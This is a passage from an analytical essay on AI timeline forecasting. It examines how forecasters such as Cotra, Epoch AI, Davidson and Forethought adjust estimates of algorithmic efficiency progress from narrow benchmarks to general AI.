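Gundlach and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They wanted to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measure each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for the same performance. An innovation is scale-invariant if its gain is the same in small and large runs, and scale-dependent if its gain changes with compute.

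The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, on a tiny Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, reduced it by a factor of 1.87. AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with an older optimiser. Changing the learning rate schedule made almost no difference.

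The savings also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four components returned to roughly their 2017 form. If the individual gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but they measured 1.33 times. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, compared with 21.7-fold if the gains multiplied. They compare swapping in one old part to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform far worse there than in the original Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each new part contributed.

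Even with generous allowances for better data and other things they did not test, the gains at this small scale came to less than 100-fold. To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 20.5 and 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results of each family:

loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

Loss is the model's error in predicting text, *C* is training compute, and 1.9 is the part of the error that no model can remove. The exponent *α* measures how quickly the rest of the error falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the retro one, so the improvements made since 2017 reduce the compute needed for a given loss by about the same factor at every scale. For the LSTM, *α* was only 0.067.

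At equal loss, the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM is proportional to *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about *C*^0.28, where *C* is the LSTM's compute. The advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in *C*. In the experiments it was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower level. Extrapolated to 2017 compute levels, it would be about 77-fold.

Another scale-dependent gain came from correcting the rule for how to use extra compute. Under Kaplan scaling, which was widely cited until 2022, developers would use most of it to make the model bigger. Chinchilla scaling, which replaced it, increases model size and the amount of training text equally. The two rules give similar results in the range where researchers had tested Kaplan scaling, but diverge beyond it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction produced a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale, assuming developers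 had actually followed the old rule.

When they extrapolate everything to a typical notable model of 2023, they account for a 3,360-fold gain, 88% of which comes from these two innovations on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they think the gain could be as little as 20-fold. Over the same 11 years, a 3,360-fold gain implies a halving time of about 11 months, and a 20-fold gain implies about 31 months. Someone applying the halving time measured on small models to large ones would need to multiply it by roughly 0.4.

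That number depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale of interest, and that the dependence on scale might change at larger scales. In one version of Gundlach and colleagues' own check, if the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, which gives halving times of about 15 and 9 months respectively. They also admit that people have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

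Other work supports the general pattern. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes tests on a model of about 165 million parameters, in which three innovations that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. He contrasts this with a factor of 10 to 50 for the Transformer at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that Gundlach and colleagues may have missed a scale-dependent gain by assigning a constant factor of 2 to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. It cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold for these models, growing with compute.

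These figures all concern text prediction, and nobody has shown the same effect for useful abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on one scale, had too few suitable models to test for it. Some gains may also shrink as models get larger. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of training text matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn mediocre text too.

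### What scale-dependent gains do to a forecast

A compute-timeline model adds the OOM rate of algorithmic progress to the growth of physical compute as though the two were independent. With scale-dependent gains they are not, because the algorithms only deliver the larger saving if somebody pays for the larger run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this. In the usual model, capability is the product of algorithmic quality *A* and training compute *T*. The alternative is

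capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

so that once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. If spending slows down in a world like that, algorithmic progress slows down too, and a fixed adjustment factor makes the forecast too optimistic.

The measured rate also depends on which old algorithm serves as the baseline. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical field that switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then builds larger models for seven years without inventing any new algorithms. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the usual method still records a tenfold algorithmic gain over those years. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at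 a constant factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers.

Cotra's requirements distribution is for 2020 algorithms, and the Transformer was already standard by then. Her starting point therefore includes the compute saved by switching from LSTMs to Transformers, the largest item in Gundlach and colleagues' total, and treating it as future progress would count it twice. She could still count the correction to the scaling rule and any scale-dependent innovations that came later.

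### More people, more money and better data

General models attract far more researchers and money than any single narrow task, which should make progress on them faster. Epoch AI mentions that the training data supplier Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. No ImageNet team had comparable resources. The size of the effect is unclear because it depends on how much progress additional research produces, and Epoch AI describes estimates of that relationship as very uncertain. If ideas get harder to find as a field matures, a one-time increase in effort speeds up progress only temporarily, and a lasting speedup requires effort to keep growing faster. Under the contingent explanation of benchmark scores, the money also has to cover many separate abilities.

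A large part of that money buys better data, which the ImageNet series deliberately excludes by training every network on the same photographs. Patel and Han measured the effect of better data on language models by combining the text collections described earlier with model designs from the same years, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 in 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better designs reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, while better text reduced it by a factor of 12 over the same period.

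The two savings did not fully multiply. Their product is about 44, but when Patel and Han compared the 2019 model and text with those of 2025, efficiency had grown 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period. The halving time is 39 months for better designs alone and 18 months for designs and data together, so including data makes progress about twice as fast in this experiment. The models were small, the tests were easy, and most of the text collections were selected from the same archive of web pages. Patel and Han describe such selection as drawing down a finite stock, so the rate may not last.

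Epoch AI discusses another kind of data gain, distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a bigger "teacher" model. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. A forecaster interested in the first transformative system can't count much of this gain, because someone has to train the teacher first.

The narrow series also lack anything like post-training, the stage in which developers teach a language model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it made the models much more expensive to run. A single gain of this size (one OOM) raises the long-run rate of progress only if developers keep finding similar ones, and Epoch AI says there is too little public data on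 post-training compute to estimate a trend.

### Which arguments come with a number?

Most of these arguments indicate the direction of an adjustment, but its size is a matter of judgment. Numerical estimates, where they exist, usually come from a single experiment or from assumed inputs. A factor above 1 means that general progress is slower than progress on narrow tasks.

| Argument | Direction | Size |
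|---|---|---|
| Researchers optimise benchmarks directly | Above 1 | None |
| Progress comes through proxies | Above 1 | 1/*s*, but nobody has measured *s* |
| Several separate abilities | Above 1 | 1.5 to 2.25, with assumed inputs |
| Harder performance levels | Below 1 | About 0.7 on ImageNet, from 60% to 84% accuracy |
| Savings that grow with scale | Below 1 while compute grows | About 0.4, relative to LSTMs |
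| More researchers and money | Below 1 | None |
| Better training data | Below 1 | About 0.5, in small language models |
| Post-training | Below 1 if the gains recur | One tenfold step so far |

Multiplying the numbers together would be wrong, because harder performance levels usually require bigger training runs, so the effects of difficulty and scale are partly the same effect measured twice. The three measured values below 1 have a product of 0.14, which would turn ImageNet's 16 months into little more than two. Patel and Han's results also fall well short of the product of their parts. A forecaster who starts from ImageNet with 2020 algorithms can reasonably apply some of the data adjustment, but has much less reason to apply the scale adjustment, most of which came from a switch the field had already made.

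## How large is the unstated adjustment in the biological anchors report?

Ajeya Cotra chose the size of the adjustment in 2020, before most of the evidence on its direction existed. She published the resulting halving times but not the factor, so others have to infer it. In 2023, Hadshar inferred a factor of 1.7. That number depends on a guess about the halving time Cotra started from, and other reasonable guesses give factors from about 1.5 to 3.

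### Six anchors, three halving times

Cotra started from 16 months for ImageNet, 13 months for mixed integer programming, and Christiano's 13 to 36 months for the domains in Grace's survey. She gave no formula, writing only that she had used these figures as "anchoring points" and shaded them upward. She may have multiplied by a fixed number, added some months, or picked round figures that seemed slow enough.

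The blogger Nostalgebraist, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, complained that Ajeya Cotra had spent her time on the wrong components, noting that she admitted to having studied this one least.

Her adjustment produced a separate halving time for each of her six anchors and a limit on how far the compute requirement could fall below its 2020 level. The lifetime anchor is based on a growing brain, the evolution anchor on evolution, and the genome anchor on the amount of information in the human genome. The other three are neural network anchors, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes as based on the brain's processing power. They differ in "horizon", the time a model must act before it receives useful feedback. The last column of the table compares each halving time with ImageNet's 16 months.

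| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Ceiling (OOM) | Median requirement by 2100 (FLOP) | Halving time ÷ 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 | 2 | 10²⁶ | 2.6 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 | 2 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 2.25 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 | 3 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 2.25 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 | 3 | 3 × 10³¹ | 1.5 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 | 4 | 10³⁴ | 1.5 |
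| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 | 5 | 10³⁶ | 1.5 |

The anchors with the lowest compute requirements also have the slowest algorithmic progress and the lowest ceilings on it. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra explained that if training a transformative model already takes little compute, further savings should be hard to find and there should be less room for them. This is plausible, because if the lifetime anchor had the evolution anchor's ceiling of 5 OOM, better algorithms alone could reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model to 10²³ FLOP, about what it took to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

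This reasoning also narrows the disagreement between the anchors. Their medians span 13 OOM in 2020 but only 10 OOM by 2100.

The ceilings are low compared with the narrow data. The 44-fold saving on ImageNet is about 1.6 OOM, so Cotra allowed the lifetime anchor only slightly more improvement in eighty years than image classifiers had shown in seven. If each requirement fell at a constant pace until it reached its ceiling, the short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors would reach theirs in 2040, and the evolution anchor would be last, in 2053. Once an anchor reaches its ceiling, its halving time makes no difference. Averaged over 2020 to 2100, the medium-horizon requirement halves only once every eight years, six times slower than on ImageNet. The ceiling therefore limits algorithmic progress much more than the upward shading does for dates late in the century.

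Cotra also gave each halving time as a single number. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* describes the model's output as a very wide distribution with the requirements distribution at its core. The halving times add nothing to that width. According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that fixed values for algorithmic efficiency and compute prices made the model overconfident. Readers also can't tell how uncertain Cotra was about the adjustment, because she could have given the same two-year halving time whether she thought the factor was almost certainly near 1.5 or could easily have been 3.

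Her halving times cover only what she called incremental progress, the steady improvement of architectures and learning algorithms. She separately considered the chance that a breakthrough would make it feasible to train a transformative model when it had been practically impossible before. The factor therefore adjusts only steady progress and makes no allowance for breakthroughs.

### Working backwards to 1.7

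Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published the reconstruction in Appendix C of their July 2023 post. They needed an adjustment factor because the superforecasters in their tournament had predicted progress on ImageNet, whereas Cotra's model takes a halving time for TAI as an input.

They began with the ranges in Cotra's sources and guessed that her own range before adjustment began at 14 months. Her published range, as the appendix gives it, begins at 24 months. The factor at the bottom of the range is therefore

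24 / 14 ≈ 1.7

If the same factor applies at the top, the unadjusted figure there must have been

36 / 1.7 ≈ 21 months

Hadshar thought 21 months was consistent with Cotra giving more weight to Hernandez and Brown than to Christiano's wider range. Multiplying the superforecasters' median halving time of 1.6 years by 1.7 gives 2.72 years, with a 90% interval from 2.55 to 5.78 years. Using the longer halving times in Cotra's model made little difference to its output.

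The appendix gives Cotra's range as 24 to 36 months, but the main text of the same post gives it as 2 to 3.5 years, or 24 to 42 months. The table above shows that the wider range is correct. Only the lifetime anchor has a halving time of 3.5 years, so the appendix's range seems to omit it. Including it raises the implied top of the unadjusted range from 21 months to about 25, but does not change the factor of 1.7, which comes entirely from the bottom of the range.

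### Does the check at the top of the range test anything?

The figure of 21 months looks like confirmation, because it falls comfortably inside Christiano's range. But many other factors would have passed the same test. For both ends of Cotra's true range, 24 and 42 months, to come from somewhere between 13 and 36 months, the factor has to satisfy

24 / factor ≥ 13 and 42 / factor ≤ 36

and any value from about 1.17 to 1.85 does. With the appendix's range of 24 to 36 months, even a factor of 1 passes. Cotra's statement that she shaded the figures upward rules that out, but the arithmetic does not.

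The check also assumes that the spread in Cotra's halving times came from a spread in the narrow data. But Cotra says she gave some anchors longer halving times because she thought they had less room for improvement. She could have done that after starting every anchor from the same number, in which case there was no unadjusted range of 14 to 21 months.

Her published halving times therefore combine at least two corrections. One accounts for the difference between narrow and general progress, and her reasons for it apply equally to all six anchors. The other depends on how much room for improvement each anchor has. If she started from 16 months for every anchor, she could have applied a general factor of 1.5, then lengthened the halving times for the short-horizon and genome anchors by another factor of 1.5 and for the lifetime anchor by 1.75. Or she could have applied a general factor of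 1.9, shortened the halving times for the three anchors with the highest requirements by a fifth, and lengthened the others by smaller factors than in the first procedure. Both procedures give the same table.

Her wording fits the first version better, because she said that anchors requiring less compute had less room for improvement and did not mention an extra adjustment for those requiring more. On that reading, the two-year halving times include little besides the general correction.

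### What other starting values give

The guess of 14 months is a compromise between the two figures in Hernandez and Brown. Cotra called their paper her main source, and only its 16-month figure describes machine learning, so 16 months is at least as natural a starting point. The factor also depends on which of Cotra's halving times is used, so the table gives it for several combinations. The 30-month column uses the midpoint between two and three years, which is close to the 31-month average of all six anchors.

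| Starting halving time | To 24 months | To 30 months | To 36 months | To 42 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months (mixed integer programming) | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 14 months (Hadshar's guess) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 16 months (ImageNet) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.25 | 2.6 |
| 24.5 months (middle of Christiano's range) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The bottom row is unlikely for the two-year anchors because it would mean that Cotra had not adjusted them at all. The other rows are all compatible with what she wrote. As a single factor for the whole model, 1.9 is defensible, which is the ratio of the midpoint to 16 months, but 1.5 is better supported as a correction for narrowness alone.

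Rounding adds more uncertainty. Cotra's halving times are all whole or half years, which suggests that she chose them by judgment. If "2 years" means anything from 21 to 27 months, the factor ranges from 1.3 to 1.7 for a 16-month start and from 1.5 to 1.9 for a 14-month start. The second digit of 1.7 therefore means very little.

### One equation with two unknowns

All these alternatives exist because a reader knows only the product of two numbers:

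published halving time = adjustment factor × starting halving time

A published value of 24 months is equally compatible with 1.5 × 16, 1.7 × 14 and 1.85 × 13. Having six anchors doesn't help to identify the right combination, because Cotra's view of how much room for improvement an anchor had is a separate unknown for each one.

It isn't certain whether she multiplied 14 months by 1.7 or added ten months to get 24. The two methods give different results when applied to other starting values. Multiplying the superforecasters' 1.6 years by 1.7 gives 2.7 years, while adding ten months gives 2.4. For the nine-month halving time that Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated for ImageNet, multiplying gives about 15 months and adding gives 19.

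The ambiguity doesn't affect Cotra's own forecast, since her model uses only the product. It matters when the narrow data change and a forecaster has to decide whether to keep the old factor or the old result. Keeping a factor of 1.5 with the nine-month estimate gives a halving time of 13.5 months. If the forecaster instead keeps the result at 24 months, the factor rises to 2.7, and Cotra's reasons for slower general progress would have to justify a much larger adjustment than before.

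Hadshar faced this choice in a personal follow-up, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* (2023). The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had reviewed the main post, pointed out that nine months was about 30% shorter than the figures Cotra had used. That is right for 13 months, but nine months is 44% shorter than 16 months. Kokotajlo also argued for faster progress because measuring gains on existing benchmarks misses the qualitative change when a model acquires a new ability. Hadshar had not looked into this effect but expected it to be smaller than the one Cotra described. She cut Cotra's halving times by 35%, to between 1.3 and 2.3 years.

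Most of that cut reflects the newer data, so Hadshar barely changed Cotra's adjustment. But the same ambiguity affects Hadshar's result. Her shortest halving time is 1.3 years, or just under 16 months, which implies an adjustment factor of 1.7 relative to the nine-month estimate but no adjustment relative to Hernandez and Brown's figure.

### What changed in 2022

If Cotra herself had adopted newer data from narrow benchmarks and shortened her halving times in proportion, readers could have inferred that she was applying a fixed adjustment factor. If she had adopted the data but left the halving times unchanged, they could have inferred that she was judging the final figure directly.

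*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022) moved her median for TAI to 2040, mostly for reasons unrelated to the speed of algorithmic progress. She had previously imagined a transformative model would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do. By 2022 she thought it would probably be enough to automate most machine learning research and engineering, because the resulting systems could then speed up the rest. This lowered her estimates of the model size and horizon needed.

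She had also expected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that developers would have to train this ability by having the model master many complex skills from scratch. Each skill might take hours or longer to learn, which implies a long horizon and a lot of compute. In the update she argued that the first transformative models could probably do without this ability, which made short-horizon training more plausible. She also gave scaled-up GPT-3-style language models their own place among the anchors.

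Cotra's hardware figures changed too. Hadshar lists three corrections: newer chips did two to three times as much computation per dollar as the chip Cotra had assumed, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had used, and developers were using about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. Multiplied together, these make compute roughly 6 to 13 times cheaper than she had assumed, a one-time correction that works like a level factor.

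Cotra seems to have kept her original halving times while the estimate for ImageNet was getting shorter, though the evidence is indirect. In a comment on the update, a reader asked whether she still believed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, given that Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI and others thought newer data pointed to about one year. Hadshar's comparison, published eleven months after the update, uses Cotra's 2022 figure for hardware but still gives 2 to 3.5 years for algorithms. Cotra reviewed that post before publication and would probably have noticed an outdated number. With the reader's one-year figure, keeping 2.5 years means raising the adjustment factor from 1.9 to 2.5.

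If she did keep them, her model assumed slower algorithmic progress on average after the update. The update shifted weight towards the short-horizon anchor, which has a three-year halving time and a ceiling of 2 OOM, and away from anchors with two-year halving times and higher ceilings. Her forecast still moved ten years closer because the lower compute requirement more than offset the slower progress.

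### Leaving the factor out

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute used the 1.7 only as a robustness check, because Cotra had not been explicit about her method and they did not want to add more subjectivity to their main analysis.

This concern is reasonable, because the superforecasters had answered a question about image classifiers and nobody had asked them how progress there relates to progress towards TAI. If the researchers had multiplied the answers by their own guess at Cotra's factor, they would have presented a mixture of the superforecasters' opinions, Cotra's and their own under the superforecasters' name. Leaving the figure unadjusted also makes the analysis easy to reproduce, and the appendix shows the alternative.

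But the model requires a halving time for TAI, and entering the ImageNet figure means choosing a factor of 1. That choice is as much a judgment about general progress as 1.7 is, and 1 is probably a worse guess at what the superforecasters believed, since few of them would have said that the two rates were exactly equal. The analysis already relied on similar judgments. It extended a forecast for 2024 to 2030 out to 2100, and it used one halving time for all six anchors, whereas Cotra varied hers.

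The omission matters most for the comparison of inputs, where the superforecasters seem more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, although they were more conservative about spending and hardware prices. A factor of 1.7 raises the superforecasters' halving time to 2.72 years, close to the middle of Cotra's range, and the apparent disagreement disappears. Factors of 1.5 and 1.9 give 2.4 and about 3 years, which are also within her range. Any factor between 1.25 and about 2.2 would give a halving time in that range, so this conclusion doesn't require knowing which factor Cotra used.

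## Which forecasts state their adjustment as a number?

Readers have to work out Cotra's adjustment themselves, but Epoch AI's 2023 *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives a factor of 1.5. Epoch's researchers expected progress towards transformative AI to run at about two-thirds of the pace of computer vision. Few other forecasters give a number. Most later forecasting models start from language models or from research productivity, and the corrections their builders do make mostly assume faster progress.

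### A multiplier from a poll

The Direct Approach model starts from Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of progress in computer vision, 0.4 OOM a year (80% interval 0.244 to 0.775), which is a halving time of about nine months (range 5 to 15). Epoch AI multiplies this rate by a domain transfer multiplier, which it set by polling its own researchers on how much faster or slower they expected progress on potentially transformative models to be. Epoch AI describes the result as a lognormal distribution with parameters −0.410 and 0.488.

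In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The two parameters are the mean and standard deviation of that curve, in natural logarithms, so

median = e^(−0.410) ≈ 0.66

10th percentile = e^(−0.410 − 1.28 × 0.488) ≈ 0.36

90th percentile = e^(−0.410 + 1.28 × 0.488) ≈ 1.24

Epoch AI's researchers left about a one-in-five chance that the multiplier is above 1, meaning that general progress is faster than progress in vision. The multiplier is above 1 when its logarithm is above 0, which is 0.84 standard deviations (0.410/0.488) above the logarithm's mean. About a fifth of a bell curve's area lies beyond that point.

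As an adjustment factor, the median is 1.5, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 2.8. The 1.7 that Hadshar reconstructed for Cotra is close to the middle of that range. But the similar factors produce different forecasts because the starting values differ. Epoch AI's nine months becomes about 13.6 months after adjustment, while Cotra's halving times are 24 to 42 months.

At the median values, general progress is the unadjusted rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year multiplied by an adjustment factor of 0.66, or about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year. Over ten years this reduces the compute requirement about 450-fold, compared with 10,000-fold at the unadjusted rate.

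The multiplier is also slightly more uncertain than the baseline estimate for vision. Its 90th percentile is 3.5 times its 10th, compared with 3.2 times for the baseline. If the two are independent and the baseline is also roughly lognormal, the 80% interval for the general rate runs from about 0.11 to 0.62 OOM a year. Even a perfect measurement of progress in vision would remove less than half of the variance in the logarithm of that rate. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a plain-language guide to the model, describes the multiplier but mostly tests sensitivity to the slowdown factor and to the amount of text an AI must write before a judge can recognise it.

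The last step is the ceiling, which also comes from an internal poll. Its median is 5.2 OOM, slightly above the highest of Cotra's ceilings, and its 80% interval runs from 2.2 to 12 OOM. If *G* is the gain without a ceiling and *L* is the largest possible gain, the model uses

gain = *L* × (1 − e^(−*G*/*L*))

The formula lowers the gain by only 5% when *G* is a tenth of *L*, and by 37% when the two are equal. The ceiling makes little difference until *G* is within an order of magnitude of *L*, which at the median values happens about 16 years after the model's 2022 starting point. The domain transfer multiplier, however, affects the forecast from the first year.

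### An older baseline in the appendix

The technical appendix to the Direct Approach model gives a different baseline, a normal distribution with a mean of 0.550 OOM a year and a standard deviation of 0.156. Its 80% interval, 0.35 to 0.75, is the same as the one Epoch AI gives for an earlier internal poll on algorithmic progress. Epoch AI says it replaced that poll with the computer vision estimate on 31 July 2023, so it seems to have changed the model and left the old numbers in the appendix.

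Anyone who rebuilds the model from the appendix will get a median rate of about 0.37 OOM a year, a halving time of 10 months instead of 13.6. They may also be adjusting twice for the difference between computer vision and general AI. The appendix describes the 0.550 as an extrapolation from computer vision, which would need a multiplier, but the note about the July change describes the poll simply as an estimate of algorithmic progress. If the researchers polled were asked for the overall rate, their answers would already allow for any such difference.

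### Polling the rate or polling the factor

On that second reading, Epoch AI's researchers gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. A general rate of 0.55 OOM a year is about 1.4 times the vision rate of 0.4, an adjustment factor of 0.73. When asked for the multiplier directly in the poll, they gave a median of 0.66, which implies slower general progress. They may have thought vision was improving faster than 0.4 OOM a year, or people may answer the two questions differently.

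Asking for the overall rate avoids the need to define a narrow baseline, and respondents can draw on language models, vision and anything else they know. But their answer doesn't show how they weighed this evidence, so a reader can't update one part when new data arrive. Asking this way may also make people too confident. The poll's interval of 0.35 to 0.75 spans about a factor of two, while the baseline and multiplier together span a factor of more than five. Some of that extra width may be artificial, because the model draws the baseline and multiplier separately, while a researcher who distrusts a high vision estimate would probably choose a lower multiplier to compensate.

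If forecasters poll researchers only on the adjustment factor, they can later replace the baseline and keep everything else. Epoch AI did this in October 2023, when it raised the baseline interval from 0.21–0.65 to 0.244–0.775 orders of magnitude a year and listed no change to the factor. The general rate rose by the same proportion as the baseline, a little under a fifth. As with Cotra's factor, this update is right only if the researchers had judged the ratio between the two rates and not the general rate.

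A poll can establish what a group of well-informed people believed at a particular time, but not how fast general progress is. Its number is still useful because critics can see it and substitute their own, which Cotra's readers could not do. The respondents had no transformative model to measure either, and they shared an office culture and drew on the same few studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The published curve doesn't show how much of its width comes from disagreement between respondents and how much from each respondent's own uncertainty. Epoch AI also warns that the model's outputs are not its authors' all-things-considered views.

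### Davidson and GATE leave the factor out

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, also from 2023, has no transfer factor. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his report for Open Philanthropy, he cites ImageNet halving times of 16 and 10 months and adds that progress seems "if anything faster" for language models. He estimates that software efficiency currently doubles roughly once a year. Dividing that 12-month halving time by the two ImageNet figures gives adjustment factors of 0.75 and 1.2, so he apparently used the narrow evidence with little adjustment.

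This pace is at least twice as fast as Cotra assumed. The report's median date for human-level AI is ten years earlier than the one from her framework. It attributes the difference to larger training budgets, automation by AI and heavy use of compute for running models, but does not list the shorter starting halving time as a cause. Readers can easily miss that the adjustment was dropped when a model has no separate line for it.

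Davidson's halving time also changes during the forecast. Software improves faster when research spending rises or AI takes over research tasks, and more slowly as the easier ideas run out. A single fixed adjustment factor would not be enough, because a forecaster would have to decide whether general AI differs from narrow tasks in its current pace of improvement, in how much progress additional research produces, or in both.

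Epoch AI took a similar approach two years later in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, and dropped the multiplier it had used in the Direct Approach model. In *GATE*, the growth rate of software efficiency *S* is

growth rate = *θ* × *S*^(−0.32) × *I*^0.14 × (share of the ceiling left)

where *I* is yearly spending on software research and *θ* is a constant. Epoch AI chose *θ* so that growth starts at 70% a year. Because growth is continuous, this is a halving time of about 12 months, within the 9 to 16 months that the paper cites for vision and language models.

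The exponents come from narrow tasks. The best data were for Stockfish, a chess program whose pace of progress rose roughly with the 0.4 power of research labour. Epoch AI multiplied 0.4 by 0.35 to convert labour into money, which gives 0.14. The 0.32 is 0.4 divided by 1.25. That divisor is a typical return to research in fields such as computer vision and chess, and is also the default in Davidson's model. Epoch AI does not correct for the step from those fields to AI that could automate the economy.

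With these exponents, each tenfold improvement roughly halves the growth rate if spending stays constant. Keeping the initial pace would require spending to grow almost fivefold a year, even without a ceiling. Cotra chose longer halving times partly because she thought further savings would be hard to find, so a forecaster who added her adjustment to GATE might count some of the slowdown twice.

The ceiling in GATE also takes effect much earlier than the one in the Direct Approach model, because growth falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude that remain. Epoch AI's table of defaults lists the ceiling as 4 orders of magnitude, but the accompanying text gives 5. With the lower value, the ceiling alone halves the growth rate after a 100-fold gain. If spending stayed constant until then, the halving time would rise from one year to nearly nine.

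The justification for that ceiling also relies on narrow data. Epoch AI estimates that image classification might be possible with 10 OOM less compute than a leading ImageNet model used. It also compares a human upbringing with Davidson's estimate for human-level AI, a gap of 12 OOM. Its third argument applies the same 0.4 OOM a year to language models as well as vision, which adds up to about 4 OOM since 2014. Epoch AI thinks another 4 OOM is more likely than not, and calls the parameter "highly speculative".

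The paper notes that a single measure of effective compute cannot distinguish a way to do an old task with less compute from a breakthrough that makes a new task possible. Epoch AI acknowledges that important stages of automation could therefore arrive earlier or later than forecast, but gives no number for the error.

### Returns to research

Work from Forethought, a research group, focuses on the return to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen once AI systems could do all AI research themselves, so that better software meant more research effort. Even with a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency would come sooner than the one before if *r* is above 1, while progress would slow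 down if *r* is below 1.

They also reviewed estimates of the current rate of progress in image recognition, translation, games, language models and algorithms in general. They gave most weight to language models, partly because automated researchers will probably be built from them. Relying on language models replaces the transfer factor with data from a closer domain. The training efficiency of language models had doubled about every 8 months, but they thought this estimate was too slow because it excludes improvements made after pre-training. The cost of running a model of fixed ability had halved about every 4 months, which they thought was too fast because it includes cheaper hardware. They settled on a doubling time of about 6 months, which is an adjustment factor of 0.75 relative to the 8-month training estimate.

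Eth and Davidson had to go back to narrow tasks to estimate *r* itself. The last column below shows what would have happened if they had applied Epoch AI's median factor of 1.5, so that the same research effort produced general progress at two-thirds of the narrow pace.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Divided by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.93 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.53 |
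| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 1.07 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.73 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 2.7 |

The adjustment reduces the number of estimates above 1 from five of the six to three. The estimate for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant of Epoch AI's narrow estimates, falls to just below 1. Its 90% interval before the adjustment was 0.8 to 2.4, so the change is well within the existing uncertainty. But a modest transfer factor can reverse a conclusion about whether progress speeds up, as well as change a forecast's date.

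Eth and Davidson adjust in the opposite direction. They would raise *r* by up to a factor of two for gains that multiply with better training, such as fine-tuning and software that helps a model use tools. They think new abilities, which efficiency measurements don't fully capture, could plausibly double it again. They end up with a rough best guess of 1 to 4 for *r*. If research effort grows at the same pace, each doubling of *r* is equivalent to an adjustment factor of 0.5.

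These increases account for kinds of progress that the narrow studies left out. They don't address Cotra's worry that a given idea helps a general system less than it helps an image classifier, so a forecaster could accept both corrections without contradiction.

In August 2025, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gave a lower median for *r*, 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The calculation starts from the growth of research effort and the resulting software progress, then adjusts for compute shortages and for AI becoming smarter over time. It includes no separate transfer factor. Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate. Because the median is so close to 1, that probability would be sensitive to a transfer factor.

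### From 4× to 6.3× a year

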